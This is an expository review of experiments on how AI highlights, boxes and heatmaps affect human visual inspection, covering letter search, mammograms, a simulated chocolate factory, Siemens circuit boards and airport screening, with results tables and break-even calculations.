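Unlike the red line, an AI's mark is often right, so people have a good reason to look at it. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether people also stop searching early after such a mark. They were following up a 2012 eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe that imitated computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Participants looked for a T among Ls, with some letters circled in red. They were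 more likely to miss a T elsewhere when an L was circled, and they looked at less of the display when there were circles. But they did not answer any sooner, and some displays had several circles, so it was unclear whether early quitting had caused the misses.

Moher and colleagues used at most one circle. They analysed data from 163 participants, nearly all of whom took part online. Each display contained twelve faint letters at random angles in grey visual noise designed to resemble breast tissue. One third of the displays contained a T, and the rest had only Ls.

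One group saw no circles. For the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. The good cue circled the T in 75% of the displays that had one, and the poor cue did so in 25%. All other circles were around Ls. Participants knew that the circle could be wrong, but not how often. They had 50 practice trials with feedback, then 300 without.

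A circle on an L was a misplaced highlight if the display also contained a T, and an AI false alarm if it contained no T. The experiment included no AI misses, because every display with a T also had a circle.

| | No cue | Poor cue | Good cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.12 | 2.53 | 2.87 |
| All Ts missed | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Ts missed when circled | – | 16% | 11% |
| Ts missed when the circle was on an L | – | 38% | 58% |
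| Time to find a circled T | – | 2.41 s | 1.55 s |
| Time to find a T when the circle was on an L | – | 3.58 s | 3.39 s |
| Time to answer "absent" with a circle | – | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Time to answer "absent" without a circle | 4.38 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

The good cue raised d' and reduced misses without significantly changing how often people reported a T that was not there. With the poor cue, d' did not differ significantly from either of the other conditions.

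But when the good cue circled an L, participants missed 58% of the Ts, compared with 37% for people with no cue. Nearly two thirds of the good-cue group's misses came from the quarter of Ts that the circle did not mark. Misplaced circles did not cause a similar rise in misses in the poor-cue group. These participants still used the circle, and found circled Ts faster than the no-cue group, which took 3.27 seconds to find a T.

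When there was no T, the good-cue group quit early mostly out of a general habit, and only partly because they saw that the circled letter was an L. They answered 1.17 seconds sooner on displays with a circle than the no-cue group did on the same displays without it, but they were also 0.85 seconds faster on displays where neither group saw a circle. The circle itself took off only about another quarter of a second. The proposal by Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious would explain the habit, because the good-cue group found circled Ts in less than half the time the no-cue group needed, and so may have learned to expect quick finds.

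Early quitting was also fairly reasonable. If the circled letter was an L, the probability of a T elsewhere was 20% with the good cue and 43% with the poor one. Participants' estimates were roughly right, averaging 23% and 37%. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all circled displays, including those where the T was circled.) People without a cue had a one in three chance of finding a T, so the poor-cue group had more reason to keep searching, yet the two groups searched for about the same time.

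Participants did not discover the most useful rule, that a display without a circle never contained a T. They estimated the chance of a T in such a display at 18% with the good cue and 27% with the poor one, and kept searching for several seconds. They probably missed the rule because they had no feedback after the practice trials. Inspectors who rarely hear about their omission errors may find it just as hard to learn how far to trust an AI when it flags nothing.

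Because the task was artificial, all three groups could be shown the same letters in the same places, with only the circle differing between groups. The result is good evidence that a mostly reliable mark can make people miss a target elsewhere in the image, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen to a factory inspector. Letters scattered in noise have no natural search order, whereas an inspector can check a tray of chocolate bars row by row and know when the last row is done. On many lines, belt speed also limits how long anyone can look.

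The participants also differed from inspectors in that they had little practice and faced no consequences for missing a T. They missed 11% of the Ts even inside the good cue's circle, which Moher and colleagues think may reflect the difficulty of the letters, slips of the finger and the noise of online testing. *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age* (Goodhew and Edwards, 2024) found a smaller low-prevalence effect in older adults, so experiments on students may exaggerate how much it would affect an experienced workforce.

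Some of the simplifications could instead understate the cue's harm. Moher and colleagues placed the wrong circles at random, and they note that the harm could be worse if an AI errs on the same images that people find hard.

### Targets that the AI does not mark

Kunar and colleagues used real mammograms to test AI misses as well as misplaced highlights. They pasted a cancer into some of the images and trained 24 young adults with no medical background to recognize the cancers. A red box served as the AI's cue. Of every 100 cancers, 60 lay inside the box, 20 lay outside it and 20 appeared on images with no box. The box also appeared on 24% of the images without cancer. It covered more than a third of a typical image.

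| Cancers missed | Half of images with cancer | 2% of images with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (separate group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At the low base rate, AI misses did more harm than misplaced highlights. People missed about a quarter of the cancers on images without a box, significantly more than the 10% missed by a separate group working without AI. Weighting the three kinds of cue by how often they occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5%, so people using the AI missed about as many cancers as people working alone, even though the AI had located 60% of them.

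Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance. Some reliance was justified, though, because only about one in 190 unmarked images contained a cancer, compared with one in 50 images overall. Participants with AI took 0.67 seconds to clear an unmarked image, while the group without AI took 0.93 seconds. Those with AI seem to have stopped searching early when the AI marked nothing. But they viewed 5,000 images at the low base rate and the others viewed 1,000, so practice and fatigue may account for some of the difference in speed and misses.

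A box on an image without cancer slowed people down slightly, whereas Moher's good cue made them faster. The base rate of cancer may explain the difference. When only 2% of images contain a cancer, an unmarked image is almost certainly clear and people can dismiss it quickly, so even briefly checking a wrong box adds time.

The pattern changed when participants had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. At the low base rate, people without AI missed 20% of the cancers. People with AI missed 3% when the box marked the cancer, 24% when the box was elsewhere and 16% when there was no box. Averaged over the three kinds of cue, the AI halved the miss rate. The result for absent cues at the low base rate does not support Kunar and colleagues' conclusion that both incorrect and absent cues lead to more misses than working without AI.

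Participants missed fewer masses with AI, but they also made many more commission errors. They reported a mass on 13% of the mass-free images without AI and on about 36% with it. The rate was 47% for mass-free images with a misleading box. The drop in misses therefore partly reflects a greater willingness to report a mass (a lower criterion). The size of this effect is very uncertain, because misleading boxes at the high base rate led to errors 46% of the time in this experiment but only 11% when Kunar and colleagues repeated that condition with new participants.

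The box also affected judgments of masses that people did find. After reporting a mass, participants judged whether it was cancerous or benign. They correctly identified 72% of the cancers inside a box but only 60% of those they found outside a misplaced one. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people took the box as a sign of cancer and assumed that anything outside it was harmless. If so, a misplaced highlight can cause an omission error even when the inspector searches the whole item and finds the fault. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports later experiments in which strong warnings reduced over-reliance on a box but did not eliminate it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested whether a text message alone produces over-reliance.

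### Missing a second target

Searchers often miss a second target after finding a first, as most of the aircraft inspectors did with the crack near the broken frame. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", a name that assumes people stop looking because the first find satisfies them. The evidence for this explanation was poor for years, and *How did I miss that?* states that later research showed it was wrong.

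*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews three explanations for why people miss a second target after finding the first. They may stop searching too early, they may be primed to look for similar targets and so overlook a different kind, or the first target may use up attention and memory that they need for the second. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike, but still missed some when they were identical. In another experiment, participants found more second targets if the first disappeared once they had detected it. Radiologists in an early study spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, which seemed to count against early stopping.

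Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that total viewing time can hide early stopping, because it includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target. They asked 60 online participants to find semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, and subtracted the time spent reporting each face. Participants found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 48% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one. When participants missed the faint face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one, compared with 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who stopped sooner after finding one face also tended to miss more second faces.

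Eighteen radiologists showed the same pattern. They found 69% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an obvious one, although they spent longer on each scene than the online participants did. The sample was small, and the radiologists were looking for faces in a forest rather than the abnormalities they were trained to find. Still, the experiment suggests that early stopping is one cause, though the other two explanations may also contribute.

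In Moher's experiment, people stopped early after checking a circled letter that was not a target, so people can stop early even when they have not found a target. A correct mark could cause a different problem. If an AI draws a box around one of two defects, that defect becomes the obvious one, and the inspector may stop before finding the second. None of these experiments combined a mark with two targets, so how often this would happen is unknown.

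## Simulated factory inspection with eye tracking

Earlier studies mostly used X-rays, luggage or camouflaged terrain, where people have to find targets and also tell them apart from harmless things that look similar. In Müller and colleagues' simulated chocolate factory, any deviation from a plain bar is a fault, and bars in a mould are easier to search than letters scattered in noise. They therefore thought that some of the harm from wrong marks might not appear in their study. They also tracked participants' eyes.

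### How the two experiments worked

Thirty people from a university participant pool in Dresden, with an average age of 25, took part in the first experiment. Every tray was the same photograph of 81 bars. To make a faulty tray, the researchers pasted a single defect, a little over half as wide as a bar, onto one bar. A message showed the AI's verdict for 1.5 seconds, then the tray appeared and participants had five seconds to press a key for "faulty" or "okay". The researchers told them to discard faulty trays and to move on from sound ones as quickly as possible, but did not tell them how often the AI was wrong.

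Each participant completed one block of trays with the message alone and another in which a red box also marked a bar whenever the message was "faulty". Half of the participants started with the block that had boxes. Every tray in a participant's block with boxes was matched to one in another participant's message-only block. Comparing matched trays isolates the effect of the box, even when it marked the wrong bar, because the message alone was still a correct detection in those cases.

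Of the 90 trays in a block, 60 were faulty. The AI flagged 51 of these and missed the other 9. On the flagged trays, its box marked the fault 42 times and a fault-free bar 9 times. It also raised false alarms on 9 of the 30 fault-free trays. Müller and colleagues call this AI 70% accurate because they count a misplaced box as an error. If box placement is ignored, its message was correct on 80% of the trays.

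The six kinds of defect in the first experiment differed greatly in difficulty. Participants made errors on 4% of the trays with air bubbles or nuts, but on 45% of those with fractures. A defect that is noticed immediately needs no search, so it can't be used to test whether a box cuts the search short. In the second experiment, thirty new participants looked only for fractures, on a tray made from 81 copies of one evenly lit bar. Each block had 150 trays, with the five outcomes in the same proportions as before. The researchers replaced four people, including one who fell asleep and two who could not see the fractures.

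In the table below, each cell gives the result with the message alone, followed by the result with the message and the box.

| Outcome | Errors, experiment 1 | Time, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 | Time, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3% → 5.0% | 1.6 → 1.1 s | 32.7% → 1.9% | 3.2 → 1.2 s |
| Misplaced highlight | 17.2% → 27.4% | 1.6 → 1.7 s | 29.3% → 54.1% | 3.1 → 2.9 s |
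| AI miss | 23.3% → 25.9% | 1.6 → 1.5 s | 43.1% → 50.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 s |
| Correct rejection | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.6 → 2.3 s | 2.8% → 2.2% | 3.7 → 3.5 s |
| AI false alarm | 7.9% → 8.1% | 2.9 → 2.4 s | 9.5% → 6.7% | 4.1 → 3.1 s |

### Errors and times

Over all trays, the box cut the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Participants also decided faster. The box helped even though its accuracy was 70%, the point at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops being useful. The first experiment also included blocks without any AI, and compared with these, the message reduced errors only when it was combined with the box.

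These averages depend on how often each outcome occurs. If all five outcomes had been equally common in the second experiment, participants would have made errors on about 23% of trays with or without the box. Nearly all the improvement came from faulty trays that the AI marked correctly, while participants made more errors on faulty trays where the box was misplaced. These two effects were statistically significant in both experiments, and they were the only significant changes in error rates.

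When participants saw only the message, without the box, they had no way to tell trays with correct detections from trays with misplaced highlights. Their error rates on the two kinds of tray differed by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much the rates could differ by chance. Adding the box changed the rates by 10 to 31 points.

False alarms did no measurable harm, and in the second experiment participants decided a second sooner with the box. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the images, which had no ambiguous marks that a box could lead someone to mistake for a fault. In an X-ray image, a false alarm may mark something that looks suspicious, which the person then has to identify.

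The effect on AI misses is less clear. Participants passed somewhat more of these trays in the block with boxes, although the trays looked the same as in the message-only block. The increase was not significant in either experiment, but each participant saw only 9 or 15 such trays per block and individuals varied widely, so a modest effect is still possible. Participants were also quicker to pass sound trays marked "okay" when the system could draw boxes, even though no box appeared on those trays. Müller and colleagues suggest that people are more reassured when the AI reports no fault if they know it can mark faults. They argue that this did not significantly increase omission errors because reassurance would shorten only the longest searches. By the time those searches would be cut short, participants had already found the fault on about half of the trays that the AI missed.

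With the message alone, participants often overruled the AI when it was right. In each block of the second experiment, they saw 100 flagged trays, 85 faulty and 15 sound. Rejecting all 100 without looking would have produced 15 errors. Participants made about 29 errors with the message alone, about 27 of them by passing faulty trays, and about 10 errors with the box. They gave the message too little weight, much as Douer and Meyer's students did with the coloured lights, and the box let them quickly confirm that the message was right.

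### Where people looked

In the second experiment, participants took about as long over trays with a misplaced box as over the same trays without it, but the gaze data show that they searched the trays with the box less thoroughly. They spent some of their time looking at the box and 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the tray, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no misplaced box. They looked at the fault on 53.6% of the trays with the box, compared with 74.9% without it.

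The first experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Participants spent 0.7 seconds on the rest of the tray instead of 1.2, and looked at the fault on 75.5% of trays instead of 85.8%.

Most of the additional omissions were search errors, meaning that participants missed the fault because they never looked at it. In the second experiment, the share of trays on which participants never looked at the fault rose by 21 percentage points, and the share they wrongly passed rose by 25 points. In the first experiment, both rose by about 10 points. The two measures don't match exactly on individual trays, because participants occasionally answered "faulty" without looking at the fault.

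The shorter search also explains why false alarms did no harm. In the second experiment, participants spent 2.1 seconds on the rest of a falsely flagged tray with the box, compared with 3.9 seconds without it. Because there was nothing to find, stopping early saved time without causing errors. But participants could not have known this when they stopped, so their low error rate on false alarms is poor evidence that they had checked those trays properly.

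AI misses seem to cause omissions in a different way. Participants looked at the fault on about 69% of the trays that the AI had missed, whether or not the system could draw boxes. In the block with boxes, they passed 51% of these trays, so on at least 19% they looked at the fault and still passed the tray. The corresponding minimum for misplaced highlights is 8%. An "okay" message may have raised how much evidence people needed before calling a faint line a fracture, as detection theory predicts. However, the researchers counted any look within a square more than two bars wide as a look at the fault, so some of those looks probably landed on the bar next to it.

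Participants varied widely in how they handled misplaced highlights. A few hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched extensively, and most were somewhere in between, with no clear division into careful and careless people. In the second experiment, individual error rates on trays with misplaced highlights covered almost the whole possible range, and the participants who most often answered "okay" tended to answer quickly. Decisions with no supporting evidence, such as passing a tray after looking only at the box, were rare in both experiments but more common in the second. Harder faults seem to have made people settle for less evidence, although these faults needed a longer search.

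### Did participants rely too much on the AI?

Müller and colleagues doubt that participants trusted the AI blindly. If they had, they would have rejected trays with misplaced highlights quickly and correctly, because the AI's verdict was right. They would also have rejected many sound trays after false alarms and, when boxes were available, passed more of the trays that the AI missed. The researchers found no clear sign of any of this. People who passed a tray with a misplaced highlight were contradicting the AI's correct verdict. In *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld say that people usually check the highlighted area, find it intact, and then fail to search the rest of the image.

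The researchers also argue that nobody can call a search too short without saying how long it should have been. An inspector could well be wasting time by looking hard for the one bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed.

For these experiments, though, the chance of a remaining fault shows roughly where participants should have looked hardest. A box on a sound bar meant either a misplaced highlight or a false alarm. The two were equally common, so there was a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere on the tray. After an "okay" message, the chance was only 30%. Participants had more reason to keep searching after finding a sound bar in the box than after an "okay", but they searched less. On sound trays in the second experiment, where there was no fault to find and end the search early, they took 3.5 seconds after an "okay". After a false alarm they took 3.1 seconds, and spent only 2.1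 of those looking outside the box.

As a result, about 37% of the trays participants passed after seeing a box on a bar with no fault were faulty, compared with 18% of those they passed after an "okay" message. Participants had not been told these odds, so they may have passed the faulty trays out of ignorance rather than carelessness. Still, the result suggests that they treated the box as a more complete account of the AI's evidence than it was. They trusted the AI's explanation too much while trusting its verdict too little, and a single measure of reliance would mix up the two.

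Müller and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Or they may have decided that checking the AI's stated evidence was enough, because finding a fracture among 81 bars takes a lot of effort. A dog in a photograph is much easier to spot, so if an AI said that there was a dog but highlighted the grass, few people would conclude that there was no dog. They would blame the AI or its explanation method. Training could help with the first problem, while the second calls for changes to the explanation or the job. Kunar and colleagues found that strong warnings reduced over-reliance on a box but did not eliminate it. This suggests that not knowing about the AI's possible errors is at most part of the answer, although their participants were searching mammograms.

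### What the misplaced box is compared with

The size of the harm from misplaced boxes is open to interpretation. In the second experiment, participants with boxes wrongly passed 54.1% of the trays with misplaced highlights and 50.9% of the trays whose faults the AI had missed, which is not a significant difference. Misplaced boxes appear to do much more harm than missed faults because the error rates without boxes differed. Without boxes, participants wrongly passed 29.3% of the trays when the AI correctly said "faulty", and 43.1% of the missed trays, when it incorrectly said "okay". A misplaced box thus cancelled the benefit of a correct warning, and people wrongly passed about as many trays as when the AI said "okay".

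In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller describes the chocolate result differently, as a case where missing a fault and highlighting an intact area together increase errors more than the two mistakes would separately. This is also correct if the comparison is with the message alone, since a misplaced box added 24.8 percentage points to the error rate, while the changes for AI misses and false alarms add up to only 5. But the message still correctly identified the tray as faulty, so a misplaced highlight was not simply a miss combined with a false alarm.

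The comparison with the message alone matters to a factory that already has a classifier and is considering adding boxes. The final error rates matter more to an engineer deciding whether to work on the AI's misses or its misplaced boxes, and they give no reason to consider a misplaced box worse than a miss.

### How many boxes can be misplaced

The results also allow a rough calculation of when boxes stop being worthwhile. It covers only faulty trays that the AI has correctly flagged. Let *m* be the share of these on which the box is misplaced. In the second experiment, a box on the fault reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. The gains and losses balance when

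24.8*m* = 30.8(1 − *m*),

which gives *m* = 30.8 ÷ 55.6, or about 55%. If people went on behaving as they did in the experiment, boxes would reduce omission errors on these trays as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. The actual share was 15 out of 85, or 18%, and the error rate on correctly flagged faulty trays fell from about 32 to 11%. The smaller effects in the first experiment give a similar break-even point of 58%. Including the possible increase in errors on trays the AI missed would lower the figure for the second experiment only slightly, to 53%.

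However, if more than half of the boxes on faulty trays were misplaced, participants would probably notice and stop treating a sound bar in the box as a sign that the whole tray was sound. They might then search the rest of the tray normally or ignore the boxes, so each misplaced box would do less harm. In Moher and colleagues' letter search, the circle that was usually right made people miss noticeably more targets elsewhere, but the circle that was usually wrong did not.

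By the same reasoning, each misplaced box would probably do more harm if such errors were rare, because people would have learned to trust the boxes. At worst, participants would pass every tray with a misplaced box, which would raise the error rate on those trays by 70.7 points. Even then, if correct boxes still helped as much as before, boxes would reduce omissions overall as long as fewer than 30% were misplaced. An AI that misplaced 2% of its boxes would be well below that threshold, though it would still cause some omissions that people with only the message would have avoided.

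The calculation also treats all defects as equally important and equally hard to find. A real explanation method may misplace boxes mainly on unusual defects. If those are also the most serious, the average omission rate could fall while product quality gets worse.

### When faults are rare

Two thirds of the trays were faulty, far more than on most production lines. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore probably expected faults and might have used other strategies if faults had been rare.

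In the experiment, half of the trays with a box on a sound bar contained a fault elsewhere. With the same AI and a base rate of 2%, this share would be much lower. Among 1,000 trays, 20 would be faulty. The AI would mark 14 faults correctly, misplace the box on 3 trays and miss 3 faults. If it still flagged 30% of sound trays, it would also raise 294 false alarms, so only 3 of the 297 trays with a box on a sound bar, or about 1%, would contain a fault. Even if the AI flagged only 5% of sound trays, the share would be about 6%.

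Stopping after finding no fault in the box would therefore make much more sense in such a factory than in the laboratory. Inspectors would probably do it more often and miss a larger share of the faults outside misplaced boxes, but there would be few such faults. Correct boxes might also help less, since inspectors who find a fault-free bar in nearly every box may start to check boxes late or carelessly. However, Müller and colleagues cite an alarm experiment in which people were reluctant to stop checking even when faults were extremely rare.

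A high base rate of faults can be realistic. Faults can be frequent in food production, and an inspector who sees only the images that the AI is unsure about may see a large share of faulty items. However, the inspector might also find those images harder to judge than average.

### Several faults on one tray

In the two chocolate experiments, no tray had more than one fault, but real trays can have several. The researchers expected over-reliance when a tray had faults besides the highlighted one, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) summary of a project that includes the chocolate scenario.

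Müller and colleagues briefly describe a follow-up that Müller, Mangold, Ott and Schmidt presented at a conference in 2023. The AI sometimes highlighted only some of the faults on a tray. A few participants deliberately stopped looking for more faults once the AI had highlighted one. This resembles the second-target misses in the face and baggage searches, except that here the AI had pointed out the first target.

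Only a few participants stopped after the first fault, which is mildly reassuring. But this doesn't show that the others found the remaining faults, because people can miss a second target while still searching for it. Stopping after the first fault does no harm if a single fault is enough to discard the tray.

### Fibre production and bridges

An eye-tracking study of a quite different industrial task found a partly similar result. In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025) studied ten people who each made 20 maintenance decisions for a textile-fibre production line with the help of a model. One group also saw a saliency map, a kind of heatmap. These participants looked less at the input data, trusted the model more and were less suspicious of it than those without the map. They also seemed to match experts' performance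 somewhat better, and the map did not slow them down significantly.

Looking less at the data resembles the shortened search of the chocolate trays, but its consequences are uncertain. Azadi and colleagues raise the possibility that participants trusted the model too much. But if the model was usually right, trusting it more may have brought people closer to the experts. The study also had only ten people divided between two groups, so one or two unusually trusting participants could account for much of the difference.

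A heatmap may be less useful in a task like this than a box is for inspecting a tray of chocolate. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps can provide exactly what people need when the task is to locate something, but otherwise seemed of limited use for judging images. They rarely helped people decide what an image showed, and usually did not help medical experts classify images from their own field. When the task was to judge the image, the maps helped only if the AI was correct.

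The review found mostly the opposite when people were examining the AI itself. Saliency maps tended to help more when the AI was wrong, because they could reveal that it had relied on the wrong part of the image. A box on a sound chocolate bar might therefore help an engineer looking for flaws in the system, even though it leads an inspector to pass a faulty tray.

Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, recorded participants' behaviour and bodily responses during a simulated drone inspection of a bridge, with either an 80% accurate AI or no AI. They linked performance to vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, and how participants moved their eyes over the scene. They also identified gaze patterns associated with a higher chance of missing critical information in each condition.

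Such patterns might one day warn an inspector that a search has been inadequate, but a correlation does not show that changing how someone scans would prevent missed defects. Tiredness, for example, could cause both poor scanning and missed defects. The AI's 80% accuracy is also not enough to establish what kind of help it gave. The messages in the chocolate factory were also right 80% of the time, and adding a box to them could nearly eliminate omissions or almost double them, depending on where the box was.

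### Students under time pressure

Müller and colleagues tested students, whereas the Siemens experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested factory workers. A session in the first chocolate experiment lasted about an hour, so participants had little time to develop a reliable search routine or learn how often the boxes were wrong. An experienced inspector who always checks a tray row by row might be less easily distracted by a misplaced box, but might also gain less from a correct one because they would have less trouble finding fractures alone.

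The five-second limit may have mattered as much as inexperience. In the second experiment, participants with only the message took an average of 4.1 seconds to decide about falsely flagged trays, and the researchers excluded the 4% of trials in which people ran out of time. Checking a misplaced box for one second therefore took up a large part of the time available for the other 80 bars. With a longer limit, participants could have checked the box and still searched the whole tray, although the gaze data suggest that many would have stopped anyway. With the box, they took an average of 3.1 seconds on falsely flagged trays, leaving almost two seconds unused.

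## Experiments with factory workers and airport screeners

A wrong mark may mislead professional inspectors less than it misled the students in the chocolate experiments. In 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a factory's own staff, at a Siemens plant in Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* reports this experiment and a similar test of radiologists.

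### Circuit boards at Siemens

All 56 available workers on one shift each approved or rejected the same 200 printed circuit boards from photographs. Of these, 28 (14%) had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Workers saw each photograph beside a reference image of a sound board, as in their normal work, along with an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the board differed from sound ones.

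Senoner and colleagues describe this as a comparison between "black-box" and "explainable" AI. It also compared an indirect cue with a direct one, as the chocolate experiments did, because only the heatmap group was shown where on the board to look.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound boards that a worker passed. Someone who approved all 200 boards would score only 50% on this measure. With 90 as the cut-off, the AI missed two of the 28 defective boards and flagged three of the 172 sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was

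½ × (26/28 + 169/172) = 95.6%.

Workers who had only the score averaged 88.6%, so they would have done better by just applying the cut-off. Workers with the heatmap averaged 96.3%, and 19 of the 26 in this group beat the AI. The difference was 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The heatmap group rejected 93.0% of the defective boards, compared with 82.0% in the other group. It was no slower, as both groups typically took about five seconds per board.

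The analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time (five of them in the score-only group), one who approved every board, and one in the heatmap group whose result was more than three standard deviations below that group's average. Including all eight makes little difference to the results. But if only the heatmap worker is added back, the gain in hit rate falls from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Siemens provided some of the funding but had no control over the design or analysis.

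Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task online with untrained people. In a separate experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The radiologists' AI also made two misses and three false alarms, but on a quarter as many images. Each cell below gives the result with the score alone, then with the score and heatmap. The shares of sound items passed are calculated from the two rows above them.

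| | Factory workers | Untrained people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
| Hit rate | 82.0% → 93.0% | 66.4% → 77.7% | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| Sound items passed | 95.2% → 99.6% | 96.4% → 97.5% | 67.8% → 77.2% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 65.8% → 79.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
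| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% |

No factory workers did the task without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the score alone helped them. The score alone did help the untrained people, who had a balanced accuracy of 72.4% without AI.

### Where the improvement came from

Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap helped workers both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from following correct predictions, because each worker saw 195 correct predictions and only five wrong ones. The average worker overruled about 13 correct predictions with the score alone and about 3 with the heatmap. The average number of wrong predictions accepted was 0.7 with the score alone and about 0.2 with the heatmap.

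Workers who saw only the score relied too little on a good AI, passing about one in six of the defective boards it had correctly flagged. The students in Douer and Meyer's study also relied too little on their coloured lights. The workers may not have been careless, because someone who sees a score of 85 and finds no defect can't tell whether the AI raised a false alarm or they missed something. A heatmap shows them a specific component to compare with the reference image.

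Workers with the heatmap also caught at least 92% of the defects that the AI had missed, whereas participants in the harder chocolate experiment missed about half of such defects. One possible reason is that the quality score measured how similar the whole photograph was to photographs of defect-free boards. A small defect might barely lower that score but still show up as a patch of colour on the heatmap. However, the experiment included only two boards with defects that the AI had missed, and those defects may have been obvious.

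The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without the heatmap. Their balanced accuracy rose with the heatmap because they reported fewer lesions that were not there. They also overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions with it, but the difference is about a third of an error per radiologist, and the researchers report no significance test for it.

Radiologists missed only 0.7 lesions each on average, so most of the wrong predictions they accepted must have been false alarms. They accepted at least 48% of the AI's false alarms with the score alone and at least 60% with the heatmap. The heatmap's colour may have made harmless shadows look more like lesions. Factory workers can check a suspected defect on a circuit board against the reference image, but radiologists have no equivalent because healthy chests can look very different from one another.

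### Why the heatmaps seem safer than the red boxes

Müller and colleagues' red boxes also reduced errors overall. The researchers detected the boxes' harm because they analysed trays with misplaced boxes separately. Senoner and colleagues classified predictions only as right or wrong, so they would have counted a prediction as correct even if the heatmap coloured an intact part of a defective board. Workers with the heatmap passed about two defective boards each, and the AI had flagged nearly all of these boards. Misplaced colour may have caused some of these omissions, but the results can't show whether it did.

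Misplaced colour was probably rare in the Siemens heatmaps. Müller and colleagues deliberately put the box on an undamaged bar in 18% of the faulty trays that their AI flagged, but nobody at Siemens misplaced marks on purpose. The Siemens AI also calculated both its score and its heatmap from the differences between each photograph and photographs of boards without defects, so it had no separate explanation method whose output could conflict with a classifier's. Dust or a change in lighting could still produce colour in the wrong place.

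Senoner and colleagues compared the radiologists' heatmaps, which came from a separate explanation method, with maps from two other methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This shows that the methods tended to highlight similar areas, but not that those areas contained the lesions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that most papers in industrial research show heatmaps that look right without testing whether the highlighted pixels influenced the AI's prediction. Inspectors also need to know how often the highlighted area contains the defect, which a factory can measure on boards with known defects.

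The Siemens heatmaps might have helped workers even if more of them had been misplaced. Suppose 18% of the heatmaps on correctly flagged defective boards had been misplaced, and each had raised the omission rate by as much as a misplaced box did in the second chocolate experiment. Workers with the heatmap would then have passed between three and four defective boards each, instead of the two they actually passed, but still fewer than the five passed by workers with only the score.

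The Siemens AI also made fewer errors: 2.5% of its predictions were wrong, compared with 20% of the messages in the chocolate factory, so workers had more reason to trust it. Senoner and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Those clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased AI, which may have made them trust the explanations less.

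The Siemens workers were also under less time pressure than the students in Müller and colleagues' study. They had 35 minutes for the whole set, or about ten seconds per board, and could spend longer on a difficult one. The students had five seconds per tray.

The workers' training seems to explain less of the contrast, although Senoner and colleagues list the chocolate experiments among studies that used non-experts or simplified tasks. In their own online experiment, the heatmap improved untrained people's balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for factory workers, and helped them overrule more of the AI's errors. Both groups had the same boards, reference images and quality of AI, so these probably matter more to whether a heatmap helps. However, the analysis included only 430 of the 861 people who started the online study, so the least careful may be missing.

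The share of defective boards was higher than workers would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but the benefit could still be larger or smaller on a real production line. If one board in a thousand were defective, the same AI would raise about 19 false alarms for every true alarm, enough to risk a cry-wolf effect.

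### Explosives alarms and missed knives

Some airports use software that draws a red frame around anything in a cabin bag that may be an explosive. The software does not search for guns or knives, so the screener must find those. If it frames a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife, the frame is a misplaced highlight.

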